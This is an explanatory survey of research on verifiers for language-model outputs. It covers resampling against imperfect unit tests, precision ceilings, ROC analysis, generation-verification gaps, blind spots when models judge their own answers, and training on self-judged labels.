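Early results with repeated sampling suggested that a cheap model might match an expensive one given enough attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan tested this on HumanEval and MBPP in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and used the benchmarks' original unit tests as the verifier. They then ran the programs that passed through much larger test suites, whose results they treated as ground truth.

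The larger test suites exposed programs that only appeared to work. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded every number down to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Such programs made up a larger share of the passing programs from weaker models. Stroebl and colleagues call this share the false positive rate, but it is one minus the precision. Even with unlimited resampling against the original tests, a weak model's accuracy can only reach its precision, which for several models was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available.

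They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing scored zero. When a wrong program lost four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with no penalty for computation. With lower penalties, the best limit varied much more and was far higher for some models, including the Code Llama family.

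Their simplified model, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, explains why extra attempts can do harm. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% as hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The values in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Attempt | Chance that a task still unsolved is hard | Wrong share of programs accepted at this attempt |
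|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| Many | Almost 100% | 63% |

The verifier and the model stay the same across attempts, but easy tasks get accepted answers early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks. If a wrong program loses as many points as a correct one earns, a third attempt lowers the score on average. If it loses twice as many, a second attempt also lowers the score. If it loses more than about five times as many, the system should not submit anything.

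Inspection of rejected MBPP programs showed that large test suites also misjudge some programs, so the exact levels in this study are uncertain. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which the larger suite rejected every program that had passed the original tests, and they note that some remaining failures involve ambiguous cases, such as what a function should do with an empty list. Precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, and these tasks produced most of the effect.

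Human checkers have since found the same rise in mathematics. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many samples a model needed before the verifier accepted one. Experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong when two samples were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language-model judges found far fewer errors, at most 24% in the hardest group. The paper also covers lucky guesses, so the experts' figures probably include correct final answers with faulty reasoning. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those cases. A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers will accept 5% of the answers to a question that the model never gets right.

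Iyengar later used the samples from Stroebl and colleagues' study but calculated the false positive rate in the usual sense, as the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the original study's measure falls as models get stronger. Both results can hold because precision also depends on p. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, these rates would give precisions of 88% and 97%. The tests miss a larger share of the strong model's mistakes, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

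The weak model's obvious mistakes can also work in its favour. With GPT-4o as the verifier, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering closed 75.7% of the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B, two open models from Google. This is consistent with the ceiling because they used a different verifier and applied it to both models, whereas Stroebl and colleagues compared a resampled weak model with a single attempt by a strong one. Whether resampling a weak model helps therefore depends on the particular pair of models and the verifier, and can't be determined from the models' sizes.

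### What a scored verifier can reach

Many verifiers score each answer, and a developer chooses the threshold above which the system accepts an answer. Each threshold gives a TPR and an FPR. Plotting the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A threshold that accepts everything is at the top right, where both rates are 1. Raising the threshold moves the verifier along the curve towards the bottom left, where it accepts almost nothing.

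The ratio TPR/FPR, which sets the ceiling, is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the chosen point. As the threshold rises, this ratio approaches the slope of the curve itself at the origin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this slope, which they write T′(0), determines the accuracy that unlimited sampling approaches on a question:

limiting accuracy = T′(0) × p / (T′(0) × p + 1 − p)

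This is the precision formula with the slope in place of TPR/FPR. The exception is that accuracy can reach 100%, with a finite average number of samples, if the verifier scores some correct answers above every wrong one.

With a lenient threshold, the system accepts most answers and uses little compute. Its results depend on the top right of the curve, so we can infer almost nothing from them about the bottom left. The three invented verifiers in the table all have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 at a lenient threshold, and differ only at a strict one. The model's accuracy is again 0.1.

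| Verifier | Accuracy at the lenient threshold | TPR and FPR at the strict threshold | Accuracy at the strict threshold | Average samples at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.3 and 0.1 | 25% | 8.3 |
| B | 25% | 0.3 and 0.01 | 77% | 25.6 |
| C | 25% | 0.1 and 0.1 | 10% | 10 |

At the lenient threshold, all three use 2.8 samples on average and achieve the same result. A stricter threshold wastes compute for A without improving its accuracy, triples B's accuracy, and removes C's entire benefit because C's highest scores are less informative than its middling ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that without knowledge of the curve near zero false positives, the observed results are compatible with a limiting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%. Ruling out curves like C's excludes a decline, but accuracy could still end up anywhere from its current level to 100%.

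Their experiments show such a divergence with real models. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered GSM8K questions, and larger Qwen3 models scored each answer from 0 to 10. Verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at low compute and diverged only as the number of samples grew. On individual questions, the formulas closely matched the measured accuracy. However, the researchers estimated the ROC curves from the same 1,000 answers they used to simulate the sampling, so the match confirms the mathematics more than it shows that the formulas can forecast accuracy.

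Iyengar used 32 labelled samples per problem to estimate a simulated verifier's error rates and the spread of problem difficulty, then predicted success with up to 8,192 samples. The predictions were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a standard curve fitted to the early results. The advantage was much smaller with real unit tests, where the average errors were 2.1 and 2.8 points. The fitted curve gave better predictions for choosing the highest-scoring of up to 16 software patches.

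A scored verifier can select answers in two ways. Rejection sampling draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches the threshold. Best-of-N draws a fixed number N and returns the one with the highest score. With two samples, best-of-N is easy to calculate. It succeeds if both answers are correct, and if only one is, it succeeds whenever the correct answer scores higher. That happens with probability AUC, the area under the ROC curve, so

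accuracy of best-of-two = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC

The verifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 only accepts or rejects, so its AUC is 0.8 if the system breaks ties at random. At p = 0.1, best-of-two therefore reaches 15.4%. Rejection sampling reaches 18.4% with the same average of two samples, if it randomly accepts some rejected answers to keep the average down. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is never worse at equal average compute when the ROC curve is concave, which C's is not. Rejection sampling stops as soon as an answer scores well and saves the remaining samples for questions where the first attempts scored badly. Best-of-N, however, uses an amount of compute fixed in advance and can run all N samples in parallel. With unlimited compute, both methods converge to the same accuracy, so changing the selection method doesn't raise that limit.

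The limit may extend to training. In an idealised form of RLVR, the training objective also penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues show that as this penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible model produces exactly the answers that rejection sampling would return, so its accuracy on each question equals the verifier's precision. Actual training takes many rounds, during which both the model and the verifier's error rates can change.

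### Whether a stricter threshold solves the problem

A developer can reduce verifier B's false positives by raising its threshold, and can reduce them further with a verifier that scores some correct answers above every wrong one. But a higher threshold also rejects more correct answers, so it raises the ceiling only if the FPR falls by a larger factor than the TPR.

Published reward models often fail this condition on hard problems. Bae took MATH-500 and GPQA problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved less than 30% of the time and set thresholds that accepted only 1% or 5% of the wrong answers. Most reward models barely separated correct from wrong answers. If a verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, TPR/FPR stays close to 1 at any threshold, and the accepted answers are hardly better than a random sample.

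Choosing the highest-scoring answer is the strictest selection rule, and it doesn't reliably help either. Iyengar tested it with a score that combines many verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

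Strict filtering also hurts when there are few samples to choose from. In another of Iyengar's comparisons, a software agent attempted real programming issues and a language model scored its patches. With one patch per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues if it always submitted the patch, but 25.1% if it submitted only patches that scored above 0.5. The filter rejected some correct patches, and there were no others to submit instead. A planning method fitted to labelled examples chose no filter for one patch, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more patches, though, submitting the highest-scoring one did better than any threshold tested.

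The right threshold also depends on the model whose answers are being filtered. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama 70B than from Llama 8B. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed. This requires answers labeled as correct or incorrect, and a test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to reset.

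The maximum gain depends on the verifier's error rates at strict acceptance thresholds, where it is hardest to get enough labeled answers to measure them. To be 95% confident that a verifier accepts fewer than one in a thousand wrong answers, a developer must test it on about 3,000 independent answers known to be wrong, and the verifier must reject all of them.

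## When a model judges its own answers

The easiest verifier to obtain is the model that produced the answers. Using it requires no answer key or second model, so a self-improvement loop that relies on it could run on any question. The loop improves the answers only if the model can distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and this ability varies greatly between tasks and models.

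### What the generation-verification gap measures

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the benefit of a verifier with the generation-verification gap. For a generator f and a verifier g, which may be the same model, it is

gap(f, g) = Q(f reweighted by g) − Q(f)

Q(f) is the average quality of f's answers over the questions in a task. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, Q(f) is pass@1. Reweighting makes answers that the verifier scores highly more frequent. If f gives answer y to question x with probability f(y | x), and g gives that answer the score u(x, y), the reweighted generator gives it with probability proportional to

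f(y | x) × w(u(x, y))

Here w is a rule that turns scores into weights. The simplest rule gives weight 1 to scores above a threshold and 0 to the rest, which discards the rejected answers.

In the 17 × 24 example, five of eight answers were correct, and four of the five accepted ones were, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.625 = 0.175. With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the gap on a single question is the precision of accepted answers minus the model's accuracy p. Substituting the formula for precision gives

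gap = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The gap is therefore positive whenever the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and accepts its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers more often, filtering lowers accuracy.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean the selection gap. Here it means the accuracy gained by using the verifier, so a better verifier widens it and narrows the selection gap. On the five arithmetic questions, the verifier raised accuracy from 0.5 to 0.56, a generation-verification gap of 0.06. Coverage was 0.8, so the selection gap was 0.24. Together, the two gaps equal the 0.30 gain an oracle would have produced.

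### Where checking is easier than solving

The argument for self-improvement is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model should recognise correct answers that it rarely produces. Its verdicts would then contain information that its answers don't yet reflect, and filtering or training on the verdicts would use that information.

For a model to benefit from judging its own answers, checking must be easier than solving for that particular model, not just in principle. A finished 4 × 4 Sudoku can be checked by confirming that each row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4 once. Solving it requires a search, which grows much faster with the size of the grid than the check does. Song and colleagues gave 288 such puzzles to models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts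 added 17.0 points, almost tripling its accuracy. The same filtering changed the accuracy of the three smaller models by at most 0.1 points. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the reasoning needed even for the check, and that pretraining data contain many examples of checked mathematics but few of checked Sudokus.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine tasks and found larger gains from verification on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on matrix multiplication or knowledge questions. A matrix product can be checked quickly by multiplying both sides of the equation by the same random vector and comparing the results, although the paper explains the smaller gains by saying that no quick check exists. This method can't help a model that checks the product by calculating it again.

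**A factual question**, such as the final score of a 2013 basketball game, can't be answered by reasoning, so a model that doesn't remember the score has no obvious way to check a proposed one. Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 trivia questions. The largest Qwen2 model answered 41% correctly, but the gap was below one point for every model in the family. They report this result for only one checking method, which uses the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct" without any reasoning.

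Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that factual knowledge does have a gap between recognition and production, at least for a time. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could produce it. Recognition also survived better when training moved on to unrelated facts. But when the researchers trained the models on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer and accepted both the old and the new, since the training text didn't include any statement that the old one was wrong.

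OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shows a similar pattern on real basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If those rates also held for its own answers, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers supplied the altered scores, whereas the model already assigns a high probability to the wrong scores it produces itself. Davidson and colleagues didn't test selection among a model's own answers, but they did find that plausible errors are harder to reject. When asked which song held a given chart position in a given week, models wrongly accepted the song from a neighbouring week more often than a random song from the top ten. A model can therefore recognise facts better than it recalls them and still gain little from filtering its own answers.

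**A long proof with one bad step** is hard to check because most of it is right. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models of the time wrote for olympiad-level problems. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions agree at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. An open model with 36 billion parameters accepted the step without mentioning the gap. The weakest verifiers accepted almost every step, good or bad. GPT-5, the best verifier, had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, which is the average of two figures, the share of good steps it accepted and the share of bad steps it rejected.

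Pandit and colleagues also had the three models grade their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which they take as a sign that checking is easier. This is a low bar, because a verifier that accepts every step already matches the share written correctly. A verifier exceeds that share whenever it rejects more bad steps than good ones.

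More recent models still make these mistakes. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, measured average balanced accuracies between 76.6% and 87.7% for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found that when a verifier accepted a flawed proof, it commonly either repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it, or supplied a missing argument itself and credited the proof with it.

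Better instructions recovered much of the missing ability. An automated search produced 12 prompts that together let GPT-OSS-120B find almost all of 140 known errors, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt. One prompt used the second pattern by asking the model to repair the proof and reject the original if the repair was substantial. These results support the idea that models have checking ability they don't ordinarily use. But the search relied on human grades and reference proofs to identify which prompts worked, and with some of the prompts the model rejected more than a third of correct proofs. A second search, also guided by graded proofs, combined 12 verdicts into one and improved balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points.

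### How the gap changes as models grow

Larger models are better at checking, but they also have fewer mistakes to find. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap as well. For each question, they divide the gain from reweighting by the model's error rate, then average the results over all questions.

The table shows both measures, in percent, for the Qwen1.5 family on GSM8K. Each model generated 128 answers per question, then reasoned in writing before scoring each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers kept answers that scored at least 8.

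| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the relative gap rises steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute, although the 7-billion-parameter model is an exception. The absolute gap shows no such trend and stays near two points from 4 billion parameters upwards. Much of the rise in the relative gap comes from its shrinking denominator, because larger models gain about the same number of points but have fewer errors to correct. A gain of two points is 4% of the 50 points that a weaker model lacks and 8% of the 25 that a stronger one lacks.

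The trend also depends on how the model checks its answers. When Song and colleagues used the probability of the word "Correct" instead of written scores, filtering lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy at most cutoffs. The trend appeared in base models, which have had no training after pretraining, but didn't hold reliably for the versions tuned to follow instructions. The smallest models gained almost nothing with most methods, and *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar size threshold for closed-loop training.

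A further experiment varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. The gap grew as the verifier got larger and shrank as the generator got larger. When a model judges its own answers, a larger model means both a larger generator and a larger verifier, and these opposing effects would explain why the absolute gap stays flat.

For newer reasoning models, the gain can nearly disappear. Lu and colleagues measured it as the precision of accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy, which on a single question equals Song and colleagues' gap. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, but they judged answers from other model families well. Reasoning training had made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 did gain from self-verification, which agrees with Song and colleagues'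 results on older models.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older families. If this is right, a separate check adds little because the model has already used the information. The evidence is indirect, since a phrase doesn't show that a check took place or worked, and the comparison covers only four families. Separate checking also still helps at least one recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, which gained about 7 points on AIME by choosing among its own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems doesn't by itself make it better at checking answers, but training it to check does improve its solutions.

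### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so the difference doesn't come from testing the models on different problems. Almost all the other verifiers also caught a smaller share of the stronger model's wrong answers.

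Weaker models make many mistakes that are visible in the text, such as contradicting an earlier line. Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model look for these errors and found that they became rarer as generators improved. Strong models typically failed by overlooking a case near the start and then reasoning consistently from there, so a verifier that looks for inconsistencies finds none.

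A verifier's catch rate can therefore fall even if the verifier doesn't change. Suppose it accepts all correct answers and catches 90% of visible errors but only 10% of hidden ones. The table compares 100 answers from each of two invented models.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 86 |
| Visible errors | 40 | 4 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 10 |
| Share of errors caught | 74% | 33% |
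| Accuracy after filtering | 79% | 90% |

The stronger model makes a tenth as many visible errors as the weaker model, but just as many hidden ones. Its filtered answers are still better than the weaker model's, but filtering adds only 4 points, compared with 29 for the weaker model. If the stronger model avoids visible errors by checking its work as it goes, there are few left for it to detect when it acts as the verifier.

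Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers reject more correct answers on hard problems partly because they often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution is more likely to be wrong, which leads it to reject a correct answer. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the rejections of correct answers to hard problems. Checking an answer this way is no easier than solving the problem.

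On hard mathematics problems, the verifiers' balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for the strongest of the 15 models, which included GPT-4o. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve them.

### Blind spots shared by generator and verifier

Checking by solving again can also lower accuracy, because a model tends to repeat its errors. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability 0.3, gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6, and gives another with probability 0.1. It checks each answer with a second, independent attempt and accepts the answer if the two agree. Both attempts are correct with probability 0.09 and agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.37. Only 20% of accepted answers are correct, compared with 30% before the check. If the correct answer had probability 0.6 and the more common wrong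 answer had probability 0.3, the same check would raise accuracy from 60% to 78%.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of such shared errors on questions about medical images. Six open models that can read images answered questions from five datasets and then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation, accepting 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. When a model instead solved the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error or made a compatible one in 79.0% of cases.

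These figures alone don't show that a model accepts its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes, because it might accept both equally often. So Jin and colleagues had every model judge the wrong answers of all six models without being told which model had written them. They then fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how convincing each generator's errors were. The odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

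The size of the effect may not carry over to other subjects. In the same study, the share of their own wrong answers that models accepted was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones. Pandit and colleagues' results on proofs are less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the bad steps in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those mistakes may have been harder to catch.

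Lu and colleagues found that a verifier accepted more of another model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. A verifier from a different model family therefore usually helps more than self-verification, although models from different families also share some errors.

Jin and colleagues tried to break the pattern without using another model. Their method finds a visible detail that differs between the proposed answer and an alternative, has the model examine only that detail without seeing either answer, and then checks which answer the observation supports. In a first test, it withdrew acceptance from 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also from 12.1% of the correct ones. The odds that an accepted answer was correct therefore rose by a factor of only about 1.16.

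### Teaching a verifier with reference solutions

Another way to correct a blind spot is to use outside information during training. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from the observation that a model often misses the flaw in a plausible solution but can find it when shown a correct solution. Comparing the two solutions is easier than solving the problem.

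In one problem, a sequence begins with the numbers 1 to 2020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2020. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave the limit as the plain average of the starting numbers, which rounds down to 1010. When used as a verifier, the same model accepted this solution. The correct answer is 1347, because the later starting numbers enter more of the averages, so they count for more. Similarly, if a sequence starts with 1 and 2 and each later term is the average of the previous two, it continues 1.5, 1.75, 1.625 and approaches about 1.67, not the plain average of 1.5.

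Their method uses two copies of the model. The teacher copy sees the problem x, an attempted solution y and a reference solution s. The student copy sees only x and y. Both write a verdict and an explanation of what is wrong, and training makes the student's output resemble the teacher's by minimising

L(θ) = E[D(V_θ(· | x, y), V*(· | x, y, s))] + λ × L_RL(θ)

V_θ is the student's probability distribution over possible verdicts and explanations, and V* is the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's parameters, θ. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. E is the average over training problems and the generator's attempts at them. The last term, weighted by λ, is a reinforcement-learning loss that rewards the student for a correct verdict. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

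The student learns from text it writes itself, which is scored at each point by how likely the teacher would have been to continue the same way. Training the student on the teacher's finished explanations instead brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to the student drifting from the teacher's wording once it writes on its own, which leads to situations its training didn't cover.

Two other baselines also did poorly. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly, presumably because it can't learn from a verdict alone where the mistake is. Adding a reward for good explanations, judged by a second model, had little effect. That idea comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which trained such a judge, called a meta-verifier. Wu and Raghunathan had no access to that meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so their result doesn't show that the original method fails.

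They tested the verifiers in a loop where the generator revises its solution after each rejection, for up to 20 rounds. The table gives the percentage of science problems solved. "Hard" problems are those that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of 32 trial attempts, and "hardest" are those it never solved in 32.

| Generator and verifier | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5 | 11.5 |
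| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The untrained verifier added almost nothing, while the trained one raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 1.5% to 21.0%. The larger models answered without a verifier's feedback, so the comparison with them doesn't control for effort. The problems come from SciKnowEval, which includes multiple-choice questions. If the test contained many of these, part of the gain could come from trying other options, and the results include no guessing baseline to check this.

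The gains in mathematics were smaller. On hard problems, accuracy after the final round was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. Part of the improvement came from better explanations. When the researchers replaced all verdicts with true ones, the untrained verifier's explanations raised accuracy on hard problems by 5.2 points compared with a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong. The trained verifier's explanations raised it by another 3.2 points.

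Despite its name, self-trained verification depends on outside information. The teacher needs a reference solution for every training problem, and rewarding correct verdicts requires the true answers.

Wu and Raghunathan also trained the generator inside the loop, and one of their comparisons seems at first to remove this dependence. They started with a generator that solved 23.7% of the mathematics problems on its first attempt and that ordinary RLVR could no longer improve. Training it with feedback from the self-trained verifier raised this to 31.2%. In a version listed as not using oracle solutions, the generator received feedback only from itself and reached 29.8%. After 20 rounds of revision, the first version reached 43.3% and the second 39.4%.

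However, both versions rewarded the generator when its final answer matched the true one. With the true final answers already available, worked solutions added 1.4 points on the first attempt and 3.9 after 20 rounds. The comparison doesn't test whether the generator would improve if its own verdicts also determined the reward.

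## Training on self-judged answers compared with training on true labels

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* tests what a model loses by labelling its own training data. Qi and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles with either the model's own verdicts or an oracle verifier's, changing only the source of the labels between runs.

### The puzzles and the training

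In Knights and Knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Anna says that Ben is a knave, Ben says that Anna and Carl are both knaves, and Carl says that Anna is a knave. If Anna were a knave, Ben would be a knight, so his statement would be true and Carl would be a knave. But Carl's statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave. Anna is therefore a knight, and the other two are knaves.

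Xie, Huang and colleagues generated the puzzles for *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), using a program that also computes the solution. An answer is correct only if it identifies every person correctly. A puzzle with three people has 8 possible answers and one with eight people has 256, so difficulty grows with the number of people.

Qi and colleagues used three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Each model wrote eight answers to each training puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, it accepted an answer if at least ten verdicts were "correct" and rejected it if at least ten were "incorrect". The researchers dropped the remaining answers.

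Repeated judging helps when the model's verdicts vary. If each verdict on a correct answer has an independent 60% chance of being right, the procedure accepts the answer 53% of the time, rejects it 6% of the time and otherwise drops it, so about 90% of the labels it keeps for such answers are right. But if the model misjudges an answer more often than not, repetition makes the wrong label more likely.

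The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same puzzle. For each pair it reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r))])

Here π(a) and π(r) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the accepted and rejected answers, and π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities from a fixed reference copy of the model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss falls as the accepted answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If the verifier labels a pair the wrong way round, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

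In the oracle run, a program compared each answer with the true solution, and the rest of the procedure was the same. The oracle never leaves an answer undecided, so this run may also have had more training pairs.

### How much of the oracle's gain the model recovers

The two runs start from the same model, so their gains can be compared directly:

share of gain recovered = (self-judged accuracy − starting accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − starting accuracy)

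The share is 0 if self-judged training brought no improvement and 1 if it improved the model as much as training on true labels did. The formula has the same form as Jain's share of headroom recovered, but it measures gains from training rather than from selection. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used a similar measure, performance gap recovered, for strong models trained on labels from weaker ones.

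The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over puzzles with two to eight people. One-round training used only puzzles with two or three people. The two-stage curriculum then continued with puzzles with four or five people.

| Model and training | Start | Self-judged | Oracle | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B, one round | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 13% |
| Gemma 4B, one round | 31.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 | 62% |
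| Gemma 4B, two stages | 31.0 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 62% |
| Gemma 12B, one round | 47.5 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one round | 17.3 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 16% |

The 4B model recovered about 62% of the gain from oracle training with either training schedule. Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points, but the upper end comes from comparing one round of self-judged training with two stages of oracle training. When the training is equally long, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two stages.

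The 62% is also the best result from four thresholds. With the worst threshold, the share falls to 47% for one round and 41% for two stages. The default of 0.6 happened to be best in both cases but was worst when the researchers mixed puzzles with two to five people in a single round, so someone without labels would not have known which threshold to use.

The main reason not to treat 62% as typical is that Qwen2.5 7B recovered only 16% of the oracle's gain through self-judgement, even though it is larger than Gemma 4B. The paper presents the Qwen result as confirming the Gemma results because self-judgement helped and the oracle helped more.

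The 1B model's failure has a simpler explanation, which is that it probably had almost no ability to solve these puzzles for its verdicts to reinforce. It scored 7.8% before training, and guessing each person's type at random would score about 7.1% on this test. It was also close to chance at every level of difficulty. Training lowered its accuracy at three of the four thresholds.

The models' verdicts on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers show that a weak verifier can still be useful. The 4B model accepted 26 of the correct answers and 21 of the wrong ones. Suppose its verdicts on different answers are independent, and we pair each correct answer with a wrong one. Among the pairs where the model accepts one answer and rejects the other, it accepts the correct one about 60% of the time. The 1B model accepted 16 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, which gives 52%. After one round of training,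 the 4B model accepted 31 correct answers and only 9 wrong ones, which gives 88%. Qi and colleagues stress that the smaller model rejects too many correct answers, but the largest change in these counts is the drop in wrong answers accepted by the 4B model. These rates are rough because there were only 50 answers of each kind.

### The 12B model and "98.5% of oracle performance"

The best self-judged result came from a version of the procedure in which the model criticises its answer and tries again, for up to four rounds. When it judges one attempt incorrect and the next one correct, the two form a training pair. The 12B model reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for the oracle run.

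The paper reports this as 98.5% of oracle performance (52.8 divided by 53.6). By the same measure, the untrained model, which scored 47.5%, already reached 89%. Training on self-judged answers produced 5.3 of the 6.1 points gained by training on true labels, or 87%. This share is still by far the highest for the 12B model, but it is imprecise, because a one-point change in the self-judged score would move it by 16 percentage points.

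The comparison also no longer isolates the effect of the labels. The oracle run used no revision, so the self-judged run also had better candidate answers. A run that combined revision with true verdicts might have scored higher than either. The 87% therefore shows that revision can make up for most of what self-judgement loses at this size, but not that the 12B model's verdicts are nearly as good as the true labels. Revision raised the 4B model's share from 62% to 72% but didn't raise the 1B model's.

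### When the true labels arrive

The two-stage runs also combined different label sources. The table shows every combination for the 4B model, with the best threshold for runs whose second stage was self-judged.

| Labels for 2–3 people | Labels for 4–5 people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judged | No second stage | 40.7 |
| Oracle | No second stage | 46.6 |
| Self-judged | Self-judged | 44.8 |
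| Oracle | Self-judged | 48.0 |
| Self-judged | Oracle | 53.3 |
| Oracle | Oracle | 53.3 |

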